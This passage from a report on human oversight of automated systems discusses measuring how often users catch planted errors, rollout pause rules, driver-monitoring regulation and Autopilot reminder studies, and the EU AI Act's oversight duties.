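At each stage, the developer should record the number of errors it planted, the number that users caught, how long users took to catch them and how often users stepped in needlessly. Each record should include the kind of error, the software version and how long the person had been using the system. The developer also needs to know how much people use the system, and how many crashes, incidents and near misses occur.

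Counts of interventions or approvals can't replace these records, because a change in the counts could come from either the system or its users, as with California's disengagement reports.

Releasing the system to different groups at different times helps separate the effect of habit from that of better software. If some people start in January and others in June, the developer can compare both groups in June on the same version. A lower catch rate in the January group would suggest complacency, unless the most careful users had stopped using the system by then.

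The developer should decide in advance what would pause the rollout. Suppose a catch rate of 95% would be safe and 85% would not. The developer plants 100 errors a month across the whole pilot group, and stops adding users if the group misses ten or more.

| True catch rate | Chance of a pause in a given month |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 85% | 94% |

This rule would detect a serious decline quickly. But over a year, even users who caught 95% would have a 29% chance of triggering at least one pause. The developer could follow a first warning with a larger sample before deciding whether to withdraw the system. A serious accident should lead to a pause whatever the catch rate.

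Someone with the power to stop the rollout also has to see the results. Uber had cameras pointed at its test drivers but rarely reviewed the video. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more extreme case. After covert tests of American checkpoints, a November 2025 report identified serious vulnerabilities. The Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, and by March 2026 TSA had not responded.

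### What carmakers must monitor

UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers supervised driving systems in Europe and other countries that apply it. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes for signs of disengagement and issue stronger warnings if the driver doesn't respond. Manufacturers must also report to the approval authority on how the system performs in use. But hand and eye position is only a sign of attention, and the regulation does not require manufacturers to measure what share of the car's errors drivers catch.

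The United States has relied more on recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled over two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not have been enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla updated the software to add more checks and make warnings more prominent. In April 2024, after further crashes, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. That year, Mueller and colleagues called for better guidance on designing such safeguards, noting that the regulator's advice was almost a decade old.

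### Whether warnings restore attention

Mueller and colleagues' recordings show what drivers did before, during and after Autopilot's reminders. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor the driver.

| Share of time around a silent reminder | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the road or mirrors | 77% | 56% | 74% |
| No hands on the wheel | 48% | 40% | 35% |

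The reminders got more hands onto the wheel, but they also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the central display, where the message appeared. The share of time drivers spent on phones and other activities unrelated to driving fell only from 26% before a reminder to 23% after it. When a reminder escalated to sounds, the figures were 49% before and 47% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

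The car also often reminded drivers who didn't need it. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in 52% of the silent reminders with usable video, and in eight of the nine lockouts that researchers could check. Drivers who get reminders while holding the wheel may reasonably learn to treat them as a nuisance.

Lockouts became rarer over the month, and Mueller and colleagues consider them an effective deterrent. They may be right, but one driver accounted for most of the lockouts, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, so they may not have understood what had happened.

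Warnings based on where the driver is looking might work better. To find out, a manufacturer could randomly vary how soon its cars warn drivers and lock them out, within limits it already considers safe. It could then compare how quickly drivers respond to hazards, not just to warnings.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the law, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret and override the system's output, and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents.

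These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The duties would affect the systems in this report very differently. Software that helps radiologists find cancer will generally count as high-risk because it is a medical device. Cars are mainly covered by their own approval rules, including Regulation 171. An ordinary coding agent is usually not high-risk, so the Act doesn't require anyone to oversee its work.

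Where the Act applies, it requires more than a person's presence, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist, give them full authority to overrule the software, and never find out how many of its errors they miss. European airports have to meet a more demanding standard. Screeners whose catch rate for fake threats falls below the minimum must stop screening until they have retrained and passed a test.
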